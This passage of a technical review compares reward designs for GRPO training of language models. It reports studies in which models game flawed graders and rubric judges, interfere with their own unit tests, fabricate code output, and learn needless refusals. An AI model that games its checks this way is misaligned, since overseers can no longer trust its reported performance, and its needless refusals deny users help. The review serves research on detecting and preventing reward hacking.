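| −3 | 0 | 1 | 75% |

GRPO ignores the scale and zero point of rewards, so a penalty for wrong answers and a credit for "I don't know" are interchangeable. A penalty of 1 with no credit is equivalent to a credit of 0.5 with no penalty. This equivalence fails when another score multiplies the reward. If a wrong answer earns −1 times its style score, a badly written wrong answer loses less than a well-written one, so the penalty has to stay outside the product. A credit for "I don't know" is safer, but multiplying by other scores raises the confidence at which answering becomes worthwhile. If right answers keep only 0.6 of their reward on average after multiplication, a credit of 0.3 makes answering worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

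In a GRPO group where wrong answers earn zero, "I don't know" gets a positive advantage if its credit is larger than the share of attempts that are right. This is the break-even rule with the group's success rate in place of the model's confidence. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can cancel the size of a small credit, as it does with a format bonus. Suppose the credit is 0.01 and the model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, so answering is the better choice. In a group with one "I don't know" and seven attempts, all the attempts are wrong about 70% of the time, and "I don't know" then gets an advantage of +2.65. Its average advantage over all groups of this kind is about +1.7, so training favours giving up. Without the division, the average is about −0.04, and training favours trying.

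A credit can also stop a model from learning. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time and "I don't know" earns 0.3, training moves it towards "I don't know". Once all eight responses in the group are "I don't know", updates stop, and the model no longer produces the correct solutions it could have learned from. The credit is therefore safest on questions that the developer knows the model can't answer from the material it has.

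### Credit for saying that the evidence is missing

In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such a reward for models that answer questions from retrieved documents. They fetched passages for each training question with several search methods. They made sure the supporting passage was present in half of the examples and replaced it with a distracting passage in the other half, so they knew which questions the passages could answer. The model had to either quote its evidence and answer, or state that the evidence was insufficient and offer a tentative answer from memory.

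| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid format | 0 |
| Valid format, wrong judgement about the evidence | 0.5 |
| Correctly reports insufficient evidence | 1.5 |
| Correctly relies on the evidence | 1.5 + content score |

The content score is a weighted sum of the quoted evidence's overlap with the reference evidence and the answer's overlap with the reference answer. A tentative answer from memory earns no extra reward, even if it happens to be correct.

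These gates protect the judgement about the evidence but not the answer. On a question with sufficient evidence, a wrong answer still earns 1.5, and a right answer from memory keeps its share of the content score even if the quotation is irrelevant. The reward also slightly favours answering. If the model assigns probability *q* to the evidence being sufficient, and the content score averages *r* when it is, relying on the evidence gives a higher expected reward when *q* is above 1/(2 + *r*), or 40% for *r* = 0.5.

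Zhao and colleagues trained on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, and on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. A judge model graded the answers to answerable questions. On unanswerable questions, the response had to indicate that evidence was missing, even if it guessed the right answer.

| Qwen3-4B | QASPER, answerable | QASPER, unanswerable | HotpotQA, answerable | HotpotQA, unanswerable |
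|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78.8 | 42.2 | 89.5 | 60.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.3 | 67.3 | 84.1 | 44.1 |
| ARENA | 73.5 | 20.7 | 90.5 | 38.7 |
| TrustAlign | 36.8 | 61.0 | 11.5 | 96.6 |
| GRACE | 74.3 | 74.9 | 91.6 | 66.2 |

ARENA is an earlier reinforcement learning method whose reward, according to Zhao and colleagues, doesn't account for missing evidence. On QASPER, the model trained with it signalled missing evidence about half as often as the untrained model did, as the zero-floor argument predicts. TrustAlign, which trains on preferences between responses, instead made the model refuse most of the HotpotQA questions it could have answered. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the credit, though, because each method used its own training data and prompts.

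The result also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B initially refused too often on HotpotQA. GRACE raised its score on answerable questions from 27.4 to 88.9 but lowered its score on unanswerable ones from 89.2 to 44.6, and supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of data did slightly better overall. Zhao and colleagues ran each configuration once, and none of their ablations removes the gates.

One ablation shows how a stricter evidence check can fail. Replacing the graded overlap scores with exact matching reduced the quoted evidence's overlap with the reference from 70.4 to 21.8. Accuracy on answerable questions stayed about the same, at 92.6 with exact matching and 91.6 with the graded scores. Exact quotations were probably too rare for the model to learn from, and it could answer well without them.

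### Adding a score for evidence

Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, used a plain weighted sum:

reward = format + correctness + 2 × grounding

The models had to use intensive-care records to list five likely diagnoses for heart patients, or answer multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam. A separate model estimated how likely each section of the record was to support or contradict the response's reasoning. The grounding score is the probability of support minus the probability of contradiction for the section that most strongly supported or contradicted the reasoning, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

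*CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sum for abductive reasoning, which means finding the explanation that best fits a set of observations. Its reward is the plain average of three scores: correctness, the share of the observed details that the reasoning addresses, and whether the reasoning runs from the evidence to the explanation or starts from an assumed explanation and works back.

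Both sums discourage lucky guesses, but they do it by ranking a well-supported wrong answer above an unsupported right one. The table compares them with a product, *c* × *e*, and a correctness gate, *c*(1 + *e*)/2, where *e* is the evidence score. It uses only the lowest and highest evidence scores and rescales EvidenceRL's reward to a maximum of 1.

| Answer | EvidenceRL | CEDAR-GRPO | Product | Correctness gate |
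|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, supported | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Right, unsupported | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, supported | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, unsupported | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In EvidenceRL, "unsupported" here means that the record contradicts the reasoning. Such reasoning carries a small penalty, earning 0.25 less than reasoning that the record neither supports nor contradicts.

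When the record contradicts the reasoning behind a diagnosis, Tamo and colleagues call the diagnosis a lucky guess if it is correct and a hallucination if it is wrong. The accuracy measure below combines precision and recall over the top three diagnoses.

| Model | Accuracy: untrained | Accuracy: trained | Lucky guesses: untrained | Lucky guesses: trained | Hallucinations: untrained | Hallucinations: trained |
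|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.0 | 54.5 | 6.2% | 3.4% | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2 | 53.9 | 11.5% | 7.2% | 17.7% | 4.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 44.2 | 46.8 | 8.9% | 6.6% | 13.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.5 | 49.3 | 14.3% | 10.3% | 14.4% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 52.2 | 54.9 | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.5% | 7.0% |

Lucky guesses became rarer in all five models but never disappeared. On the law test, which had only 173 questions, their share fell from 12.8% to 4.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and stayed at 6.8% for Gemma-3-4B.

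Training on correctness and format alone gave the best accuracy on all three models in the ablation, at 57.5, 49.7 and 54.2. Adding the grounding score lowered accuracy to 54.5, 46.8 and 49.3, but raised average grounding from 0.56 to 0.77 on the smallest Llama and by 0.12 to 0.15 on the two Gemma models.

Part of the improvement may be specific to the grader used in training. When Tamo and colleagues measured grounding with a different model, every change went in the same direction but was smaller, and hallucinations fell by only 0.3 to 1.8 points. They suggest this is because the second grader lacks biomedical training. Support scores also can't show whether the evidence led to the answer, because they only compare texts. As Tamo and colleagues acknowledge when discussing earlier work, a model can settle on an answer from memory and then attach a passage that happens to support it.

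Neither EvidenceRL nor CEDAR-GRPO rewards a model for declining to answer. Tamo and colleagues cite TruthRL, by Wei and colleagues (2025), as a method that rewards a model for recognising the limits of its knowledge.

Salimi and colleagues also found that the averaged reward improved accuracy. They trained four models with at most 8 billion parameters each and tested them on 11 tasks that weren't in the training data, including clinical diagnosis, murder mysteries and debugging. Every model did better on every task when trained with the averaged reward than with correctness alone, by 2.7 points on average. In one example, the model had to explain why a man gazed into a fountain and walked away whistling. The model trained on correctness alone argued that he had seen a shooting star reflected in the water. The model trained with the averaged reward correctly inferred that he had thrown in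 a penny and made a wish.

The sum probably worked because its process scores don't conflict with getting the right answer, since reasoning that covers the evidence tends to help the model find it. Salimi and colleagues also screened candidate scores and kept two that a model couldn't easily raise by writing more or by hedging. They compared the sum with correctness-only training, which doesn't show whether a gate would have done better than the sum.

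### Scoring the reasoning steps

Sound reasoning is the natural equivalent of evidence in mathematics. A process reward model is a network that scores each step of a solution. If a developer applies its scores only when the final answer is right, a lucky guess gets less reward than a proper solution, and a plausible argument for a wrong answer gets none. *SCOPE-RL* follows this pattern by rewarding useful steps only in correct solutions.

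The table shows the advantages GRPO would give a group of four responses with step scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.

| Response | Correctness only | Sum | Correctness gate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, sound steps (0.9) | +1.00 | +1.40 | +1.38 | +1.69 |
| Right, lucky guess (0.2) | +1.00 | +0.34 | +0.52 | −0.20 |
| Wrong, mostly sound (0.7) | −1.00 | −0.42 | −0.95 | −0.74 |
| Wrong, poor steps (0.1) | −1.00 | −1.32 | −0.95 | −0.74 |

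Only multiplying the scores gives the lucky guess a negative advantage. This was a defect when the second score measured style, but the developer may want it when that score measures whether the reasoning is sound. It happens only if the group also contains a better solution, because a lone right answer gets a large positive advantage no matter how poor its reasoning is.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) gates step scores the opposite way, using them only when every answer in a group is wrong. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, it uses ordinary GRPO on correctness alone. If every answer is right, it uses neither. Each step gets the sum of its own score and those of all later steps, so it earns credit for what it leads to. *VeriGate* standardises these sums across the group, so different steps of one response can get different updates.

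This gate recovers a substantial amount of lost signal, but it still gives the full reward to a lucky guess in a mixed group. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got no reward on 45.6% of the MATH training prompts, and one pass of GRPO lowered this only to 39.9%.

Agrawal and colleagues also tested using the product of a response's step scores as the whole reward, with no check on the final answer, and it failed badly. The table gives accuracy for the 1.5B model.

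| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 71.1 | 39.8 | 15.1 |
| Product of step scores | 31.2 | 14.2 | 3.6 |
| Product, only in all-wrong groups | 71.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 |
| VeriGate without its gate | 67.7 | 34.0 | 7.2 |
| VeriGate | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.7 |

On a set of hard prompts, the model trained on the product learned to write tidy, numbered solutions that scored 0.51 with the training grader and 0.03 with an independent one. VeriGate's model scored 0.20 and 0.14. Almost none of either model's answers were right. Multiplying step scores offers no protection if the grader can't recognise a good step. Restricting the product to groups where every answer was wrong undid most of the damage. The 7B model was much less affected, scoring 61.0 on MATH-500 with the ungated product and 61.7 with correctness alone.

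VeriGate's advantage over correctness-only training is smaller than its headline figures suggest. Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains across six benchmarks of about 20% for the 1.5B model and 12% for the 7B model, but the average gains in percentage points are about 3.0 and 1.6. Much of the 12% comes from AIME, where accuracy rose from 6.7% to 10%, or one more problem out of 30. The method also relies on step scores for all-wrong groups, which come from hard problems, where the scores are least reliable. Its training grader separated right from wrong solutions reasonably well on MATH-500 but gave many correct solutions low scores on harder sets.

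*What Broke & Why*, whose gate on behavioural rewards was discussed earlier, is a practitioner's account of repairs to one search agent. It is a useful report of what went wrong but weak evidence that the gate caused the recovery.

### Products and sums for tool calls

Tool use gives a developer more to check than a final answer. A program can test whether the model chose a real tool, supplied valid parameters and made every call that the task needs. Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, trained Qwen3-14B to answer financial advisers' questions by calling a firm's internal systems. The total reward is a sum, but its correctness term is a product:

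reward = format + correctness + efficiency + compliance

correctness = (all tool names exist) × (share of required tools called) × (parameter accuracy)

For example, suppose a query needs two tools, and the model calls one of them with perfect parameters but also calls a tool that doesn't exist. The product is 0 × 0.5 × 1 = 0, whereas an equal-weight average would be 0.5. If the model calls only a real but irrelevant tool, the share of required tools it called is zero, so correctness is again zero.

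The ablation keeps the training procedure fixed and changes the reward. The last row adds a stage of preference training, which uses compliance officers' choices to teach the model to avoid doubtful wording.

| Training | Tool error rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38% | 68% |
| GRPO, pass/fail reward | 21% | 82% |
| GRPO, correctness terms added | 22% | 80% |
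| GRPO, correctness terms multiplied | 15% | 88% |
| Multiplied, plus preference training | 14% | 91% |

Adding the three correctness terms instead of multiplying them raised the error rate by 7 points and lowered task completion by 8. The added version was also no better than a simple pass/fail reward. Liu explains that the model learned to make up for choosing the wrong tool by getting the parameters right, but shows no examples. Multiplying the terms still left enough signal for learning because the model had first been fine-tuned on 4,200 worked examples. At the start of GRPO, 45% of responses already had a correctness score above zero.

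This is one of the few direct comparisons of a sum and a product, but it is weakly documented. Liu names the two measures without defining them, so it's unclear whether the error rate counts calls or queries. The test set of 500 queries is private, and Liu reports no repeated runs or error bars. An 8-point gap is 40 queries, more than the random choice of queries would normally explain, but results also vary between training runs. The error analysis covers 200 failed cases, although a model that completes 91% of 500 queries fails only 45. The system also did well on two public benchmarks, but Liu didn't test the additive version on them.

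The product is a weaker gate because other rewards are added to it. A response that makes one real but useless tool call, when one call was enough, earns nothing for correctness but can still earn one point for format and another for efficiency, two thirds of the maximum of 3. Liu describes the format check as a gate that makes a badly formatted response ineligible for positive reinforcement, but in the printed formula, failing the check only adds zero to the total.

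The compliance term subtracts 10 for a breach of the rules, such as promising a return on an investment. This puts every such response below every compliant one, much as a veto would. Under GRPO, a large penalty can also give flawed responses a positive advantage by pulling down the group average. Suppose a group has four perfect responses at 3, three flawed ones at 2 and one breach at −7. The flawed responses get an advantage of +0.20, whereas they would get −0.26 if a veto set the breach to 0. Breaches occurred in under 3% of responses after 1,000 steps, so by then this would have affected at most about one group in five.

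Sums can also work well for tool calls. Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, trained Qwen3-8B on queries that need up to six dependent calls, such as finding the user's next flight, reading off the destination and then looking up the weather there. Their reward adds up to 10 points and is then rescaled:

- 1 point for a valid format
- up to 3 points for real tool names, correct parameters and correct data types
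- 1 point if every call runs without an error
- 5 points for a correct final answer

This sum contains two gates. A format failure sets the whole sum to zero, and an invented tool name removes all 3 points for names, parameters and types. A response that passes every other check but gives the wrong answer still earns half the maximum.

| Reward | All queries | 1 call | 2 calls | 4 calls | 6 calls |
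|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and final answer only | 66.2 | 94.4 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Without the check on names and parameters | 63.6 | 87.3 | 12.6 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Without the check that calls run | 71.3 | 95.2 | 14.7 | 22.2 | 0 |
| Full sum | 98.6 | 99.4 | 97.9 | 93.3 | 90.0 |

The full sum kept accuracy at 90% or above at every depth. Without training, the model solved none of the queries that needed two or more calls, so a reward for final answers alone would have given it almost nothing to learn from on those queries. The partial credit worked because it rewarded progress towards a correct answer. The model can't find the weather at the destination without a valid call that runs.

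Even so, the summed reward needed all of its checks. When Kulkarni and colleagues removed the check on names and parameters, the model learned to send most queries to a few safe tools that always ran, which earned the point for execution even though the answers were wrong. When they gave the final answer less weight, the model produced incorrect responses that passed the other checks. These results come from one model in a simulated environment, and the main comparison did not include a reward that multiplies the terms.

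The advantage was smaller on BFCL, an outside benchmark of function calling, where the model trained with the full sum scored 68.9, the model trained with the reward for format and final answer scored 66.3, and the untrained model scored 64.3. BFCL also includes queries that no available tool can answer, where the model should call none. The model trained with the full sum handled 87.7% of these correctly, up from 79.1% before training. A model trained to match reference sequences of tool calls handled only 0.8% correctly.

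## Where gates fail: fooled graders, unlisted faults and lost learning signal

Most tool-call checks use programs that determine exactly whether a tool exists or a call runs. Few other goals can be checked as reliably, and one wrong result in a gate can decide the whole reward.

### Graders that pass the wrong answers

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty graders. Rule-based checkers of mathematics answers almost never pass a wrong answer, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of right ones, often because of formatting or notation. Judge models tend to make the opposite error, and one passed 33.6% of the wrong answers on the MATH-500 benchmark. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the number of errors matters less than whether the model being trained can learn to trigger them.

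Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with arithmetic problems whose answers a program can verify. With a working checker, training raised the models from about 20% correct to about 90%. The team then broke the checker in a different way for each run. One broken checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was almost all of them. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy rose as usual, but later than with a working checker.

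Checkers that passed wrong answers did lasting harm. One passed any response that contained a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy reached 85.6% with the working checker, but stalled at 64.3% when the chosen word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python". The model that learned to open with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, while the one trained with "python" wrote code and made up its output.

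The checkers' initial error rates didn't predict how much they harmed training. One checker accepted any answer close enough to the correct one, and accuracy stalled. A stricter version accepted close answers only if they lay on one side of the correct answer. It passed fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse.

Egashira and colleagues also tried to fix this by using the working checker on some training steps. Using it on one step in ten mostly repaired the runs that had stalled. The "python" run still collapsed at that rate and recovered only when the working checker graded every second step.

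### How a model exploits a rubric judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model exploits a judge as training goes on. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The reward was a weighted sum of the judge's pass/fail verdicts, so the study doesn't test gates, but a rubric-based gate depends on the same kind of verdict.

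The runs differed only in the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared both judges with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which took part in training. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on about 92% of both. Mahmoud and colleagues don't treat the panel as ground truth, though its members agreed with human experts about as well as human graders agree with each other.

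Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge just as much.

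The result was the same on HealthBench, a benchmark outside the training setup. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end.

The team then used GPT-5.4 to describe why each of 53,447 wrong passes happened, and sorted the reasons into three kinds. The examples in the table are illustrative.

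| Kind of wrong pass | Share | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| The response meets part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a dose and its daily maximum, and the response gives only the dose |
| The judge credits something the response never states | 34.6% | The judge infers a warning from the general tone |
| The judge matches too loosely | 29.4% | The response discusses the right topic without making the required claim |

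The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of error were nearly the same. A better judge therefore seems to make fewer errors of the same kinds.

The first row matters most for gates, because a compound criterion is a strict AND written in words. The grading instructions told every judge to pass a criterion only if the response met all its parts, but the judges still passed responses that met only some. ProRubric is open to the same error because it uses one verdict for a paragraph that merges several criteria. A developer could get a separate verdict on each part and multiply the verdicts in code. This would enforce the AND, but errors in the separate verdicts would compound, as an earlier section showed.

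Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the team measures how much less probable those answers are without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the measure closely tracked the panel's reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. The weak judge's score was still rising near the end of training, so it never indicated when to stop.

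### Penalise or discard

A developer who can detect a hack must decide what to do with the response. *Steering RL Training*, an online report from the MATS research programme, compares two options. The experimenters trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in an environment with a flaw that let the model's code interfere with its own tests. Before training, the model exploited the flaw or tried to in 0.09% of its responses. After 200 steps of GRPO with no safeguard, it successfully exploited the flaw in about 79%.

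One safeguard gave detected hacks a penalty equal to the reward for passing the tests. This left them with the same reward as an ordinary wrong answer, as a veto on the correctness component would. The other safeguard excluded detected hacks from the update.

With a perfect detector, both safeguards worked, and the models wrote better code than a model trained without the flaw. The penalty kept hacking near 0%, and discarding kept it to 0.9%. With discarding, the model still tried to interfere with the tests in otherwise correct responses. The experimenters think discarding did slightly worse because it doesn't discourage this behaviour.

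With imperfect detectors, penalising flagged responses stopped hacking more reliably than discarding them, but it did more harm to coding because a false alarm pushes the model away from an honest solution. At the same detector accuracy, discarding reduced coding performance by about 2.3 points less. However, hacking exceeded 20% of responses in four of the runs that discarded flagged responses and in only one that penalised them.

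An imperfect veto can still reward hacking more than honest work. Suppose a veto catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest solutions. If hacks and correct solutions earn 1 when they pass the veto and 0 when they are flagged, hacking earns 0.1 on average, while an honest attempt earns 0.9 times its chance of being right. Hacking therefore earns more on any problem that the model solves less than about 11% of the time.

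A larger penalty can remove this incentive by putting a flagged response below an ordinary wrong answer. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, subtracting 1.2 for every flag is just enough, since hacking then averages −0.08 and honest work −0.07. Hacking broke out in only one run with a penalty, which used a detector with 90% accuracy. It broke out in none of the penalty runs with a 70% accurate detector, although the incentive to hack was stronger there, so the incentive doesn't determine whether a model will learn to hack within 200 training steps.

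The kind of error again mattered more than the overall error rate. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was right only 80% of the time during training, yet pairing it with a penalty kept hacking at 0%. A judge model was right about half the time but caught 85% to 95% of hacks. Pairing it with a penalty also gave some protection but clearly reduced coding performance.

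Detectors can also get worse as the model changes. In runs where hacking broke out, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 points between the first and last ten steps. In one of these runs, the responses grew unusually long, and the judge was less accurate on long responses. Hacking broke out in only a few runs, and the experiments used one small model, with only three training runs per setup.

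### Faults that nobody listed

Even a perfect judge applies only the criteria in its rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare medical answers from the untrained model with answers from the model trained with the strong judge. When the panel had the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%.

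The panel also rated the answers on scales from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell more for the model trained with the weak judge, by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 for the model trained with the strong judge.

The content of the rubrics probably caused this. The team sorted 12,956 criteria into those that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and those that require it to be accurate or avoid something.

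| Type of criterion | Share of rubric weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response contains something | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| The response is accurate or avoids something | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Training improved the first type and made the second slightly worse. The answers became longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. The evidence is a correlation because the team didn't train on rubrics with a different balance. It also trained each configuration only once.

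Multiplying the criteria in such a rubric wouldn't fix this. A strict AND over a list of required facts gives full reward to any response that contains them all, however many errors it also contains. A veto could make a criterion with 1% of the weight decisive, but someone has to write that criterion first, and listing the facts an answer needs is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead.

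*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports two unlisted faults in models that answer questions about images. The models had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. Qwen3-VL-235B, a judge model not used in this training, decided afterwards whether each response was a hack, such as a needless refusal. All the rewards were weighted sums, so this study doesn't test gates either.

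The first fault was refusing too often. The simplest reward looked only at whether the model refused:

| Question | Refuses | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The clean training set had 415 harmless questions and 234 risky ones. A model that refuses every question earns +0.12 on average, and one that answers every question earns −0.12, although nearly two thirds of the questions are harmless. With 260 ambiguous questions added, refusing everything earns +0.72 and answering everything earns about 0. A model that tells harmless questions from risky ones earns about 2.0 on the clean set, but one that can't reliably do so gains by refusing.

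After this training, the judge classed 42.6% of responses from the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, as hacks, compared with 18.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model. A safety gate has the same weakness, since a refusal contains nothing unsafe and always passes. Needless refusals therefore have to lose reward too, for instance by failing a second gate.

Yao and colleagues then rewarded responses for covering the words of a reference answer and stopped favouring refusals of ambiguous questions. These changes reduced hacking to 25.5% for the smallest model and 11.9% for the largest. But even for the largest model, the judge rated 26.4% of responses worse than the same model's responses before reinforcement learning.

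The second fault was invented evidence. In a chart question, for example, a model could give the right answer but support it with details that weren't in the image, and a correctness gate would still give the response its full base reward. The team tried to prevent this by rewarding responses for mentioning objects from a list of the image's contents and penalising other words. This raised hacking by 2.2 to 3.4 points across all four model sizes, probably because a model can mention listed objects without using them in its reasoning.

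On a separate set of chart questions, a judge model that looked at the image reduced hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that a check's reliability matters more than the amount of information in it. The comparison supports this only weakly, because the questions changed along with the check. Yao and colleagues also cite other work to recommend hard gates on visual evidence, but they didn't train a model with one.

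### Groups with no success to learn from

A gate can also fail when its check is perfect and its list complete. Suppose 2% of a model's responses achieve joint success. The chance that a group of eight contains none is

0.98⁸ = 0.85

so under a strict AND, 85% of groups contain only zeros, and GRPO learns nothing from them. A component that the model meets 30% of the time is missing from only 0.7⁸, or about 6%, of groups. Three independent components with success rates of 30%, 30% and 22% are enough to bring joint success down to 2%. At the 0.6% from which Li, Woo and colleagues' smaller Qwen model started in the brief setting, 95% of groups would be empty.

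Larger groups help slowly. With 64 responses per prompt, as in DeepSeekMath, 27% of groups would still contain no successful response. Getting that down to 6% would take about 141 responses per prompt.

Agrawal and colleagues give one formula that covers both all-wrong and all-right groups. If each response succeeds with probability *p*, a group of *G* responses has identical rewards with probability

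*p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*

At a success rate of 95%, all eight responses get the same pass/fail reward in about two thirds of groups of eight. *PAPO (2026)* reports that the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% while Qwen2.5-7B trained on a pass/fail reward. A correctness gate preserves some of the learning signal, because correct answers still differ in their auxiliary scores.

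Uniform groups also weaken the updates from the other groups when the training code averages over all responses. In *Selective Rollout (2026)*, about 40% of responses had zero advantage. Dropping some of the uniform groups early reduced this to about 28% and made the average update 16% larger. This saves computation and strengthens the signal from the other groups, but it doesn't provide successful examples for prompts where every response failed.

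### Ways to recover the signal

Before changing a reward that is stuck at zero, a developer should check whether the responses are actually wrong. *What Broke & Why* recommends first checking the program that extracts the answer from the response, since a formatting mismatch can make correct answers score zero.

One remedy is to add requirements in stages. Take the three components above and suppose that training on each stage raises the new component to 80% before the next stage begins. If the components are independent and the earlier ones hold steady, the empty groups look like this:

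| Requirements in the gate | Joint success at the start of the stage | Groups of eight with no success |
|---|---|---|
| All three from the beginning | 2% | 85% |
| First only | 30% | 6% |
| First and second | 24% | 11% |
| All three, added last | 14% | 30% |

The main goal should come first, because a model that has already learned to guess may not recover.

Two experiments tested introducing rewards in stages, though neither isolates the effect of a gate. *DHRCL (2026)*, a method for training models to write code, uses rewards for valid syntax, successful execution, passing tests and structural similarity to a reference program. Moving to the next stage when progress levelled off worked better than a fixed combination of rewards or a preset schedule. In robotics, *Decoupling Task and Behavior (2026)* reports that learning the main task first and adding the other reward terms later clearly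 beat using the full reward from the start. The exact timing of the switch mattered little as long as the robot had enough time to learn the task first.

*What Broke & Why* likewise puts the correctness gate last for language models, after fine-tuning and partial credit, when the model starts to hack a combined reward.

A second remedy is to keep the auxiliary factors above zero, as the bounded length penalties described earlier do. The correctness factor should still reach zero. If wrong answers kept even a hundredth of their reward, GRPO would amplify the differences in style among them, as it does with a small format bonus.

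Partial credit is safer when it measures progress on the requirement itself. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents (2026)* describes a question-answering model trained on responses in groups of four. At first, a response earned credit only if it exactly matched the reference answer. Almost none did, so nearly all the reward came from formatting, worth at most 0.2. When the developers scored word overlap with the reference instead, the task reward reached 0.23 by the fifth step and varied enough within groups for the model to learn.

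*ScopeIF (2026)* gives partial credit for nearly following an instruction. If an instruction applies to several paragraphs, for example, each paragraph scores 1 if it complies and less the further it is from complying, and the instruction's score is the geometric mean of the paragraph scores. Averaging these scores across instructions would let several near misses outweigh full compliance, so the method first rewards each fully met instruction and uses the graded scores only for the rest. A response that fully meets more instructions always gets a higher reward.

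*When Errors Can Be Beneficial (2026)* directly compares partial credit with a strict AND by training Qwen3-1.7B to follow pairs of instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the response followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. The model sometimes learned both instructions faster with the strict reward. But when it already followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could teach both quickly even where the strict reward taught nothing. This is probably because the model soon masters the easy instruction, and then only the hard one creates differences in reward within a group of responses.

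A developer can instead keep the gate and change the prompt. *Replay Failures as Successes (2025)* takes a response that followed only some of its instructions and removes the unmet ones from the prompt. The response then counts as a full success, which gives the model an example to learn from without rewarding partial success on the original prompt.

Choosing prompts of suitable difficulty works in a similar way. *Learning on the Job (2025)* shows that, for a pass/fail reward and a very large group, the average size of the advantage is greatest when half the responses succeed. Under the same assumptions, the average at success rate *p* is 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 1 at 50% and 0.28 at 2%.

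Changing GRPO itself also helps, but only partly. *MDP-GRPO (2026)* adjusts the algorithm to preserve a learning signal when full successes are rare. On prompts with five requirements, its best version met all of them about 20% of the time, versus about 12% for ordinary GRPO. Both rates fell as the number of requirements grew.

### When grading errors meet rare successes

False passes do more harm during training when success is rare. Suppose a check passes 90% of the responses that achieve joint success and 2% of those that don't. If the true success rate is 30%, about 5% of the rewarded responses are bad. If the true rate is 2%, the same check passes 1.8% of all responses correctly and 1.96% wrongly, so just over half of the rewarded responses are bad.

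If the check fails the only good response in a group of eight and passes one bad one, the bad response gets an advantage of +2.65, as large as a real success would get. The good response gets −0.38, the same as the six other bad ones. With an equal-weight sum over ten criteria, each error would have changed a reward by 0.1.

Both problems are worst on hard prompts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. As the model writing the responses got stronger, the share of bad responses the judge rejected fell from 68% to 17%. A strict gate already leaves few successes on hard prompts, and a judge like this would discard about half of them and let through most of the failures.

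The fixes for lost learning signal can make hacking easier. Partial credit and lower thresholds reward more responses, including more that succeed only by fooling the check. Discarding suspicious responses can have a similar effect. In one run of *Steering RL Training*, the detector flagged more than half the responses, and the few hacks it missed dominated the small number left to learn from.

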